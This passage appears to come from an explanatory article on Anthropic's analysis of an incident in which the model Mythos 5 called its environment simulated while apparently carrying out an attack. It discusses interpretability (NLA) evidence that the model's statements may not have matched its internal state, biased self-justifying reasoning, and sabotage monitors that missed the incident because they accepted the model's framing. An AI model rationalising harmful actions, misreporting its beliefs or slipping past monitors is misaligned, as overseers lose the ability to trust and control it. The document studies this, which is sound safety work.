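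Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, though the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. A second interpretability tool, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word, found signs of words like "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

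This caution is justified. The part of an NLA that writes the descriptions normally starts as a copy of the model and receives one activation at a time. Copies of Mythos 5 given the evidence one piece at a time usually judged it to be real, so the NLA may have reached the same conclusion itself instead of detecting a doubt in the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA could make inferences that go beyond the activation. The 44 actions would be stronger evidence if the same signal rarely appeared when a model was in a simulation.

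NLAs also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may accurately describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

Anthropic's revised conclusion, that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way, rests mainly on behaviour. Its first conclusion also relied on behaviour, but only on what the models wrote during the incidents. Anthropic corrected it mostly by varying the situation, as Friedman and Duede recommend. The results don't settle whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation or only accepted this to continue its task. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

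The distinction may matter little to someone who has to stop such an attack, but whether to trust the model's account matters a great deal. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They caught the other incidents in the test but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.
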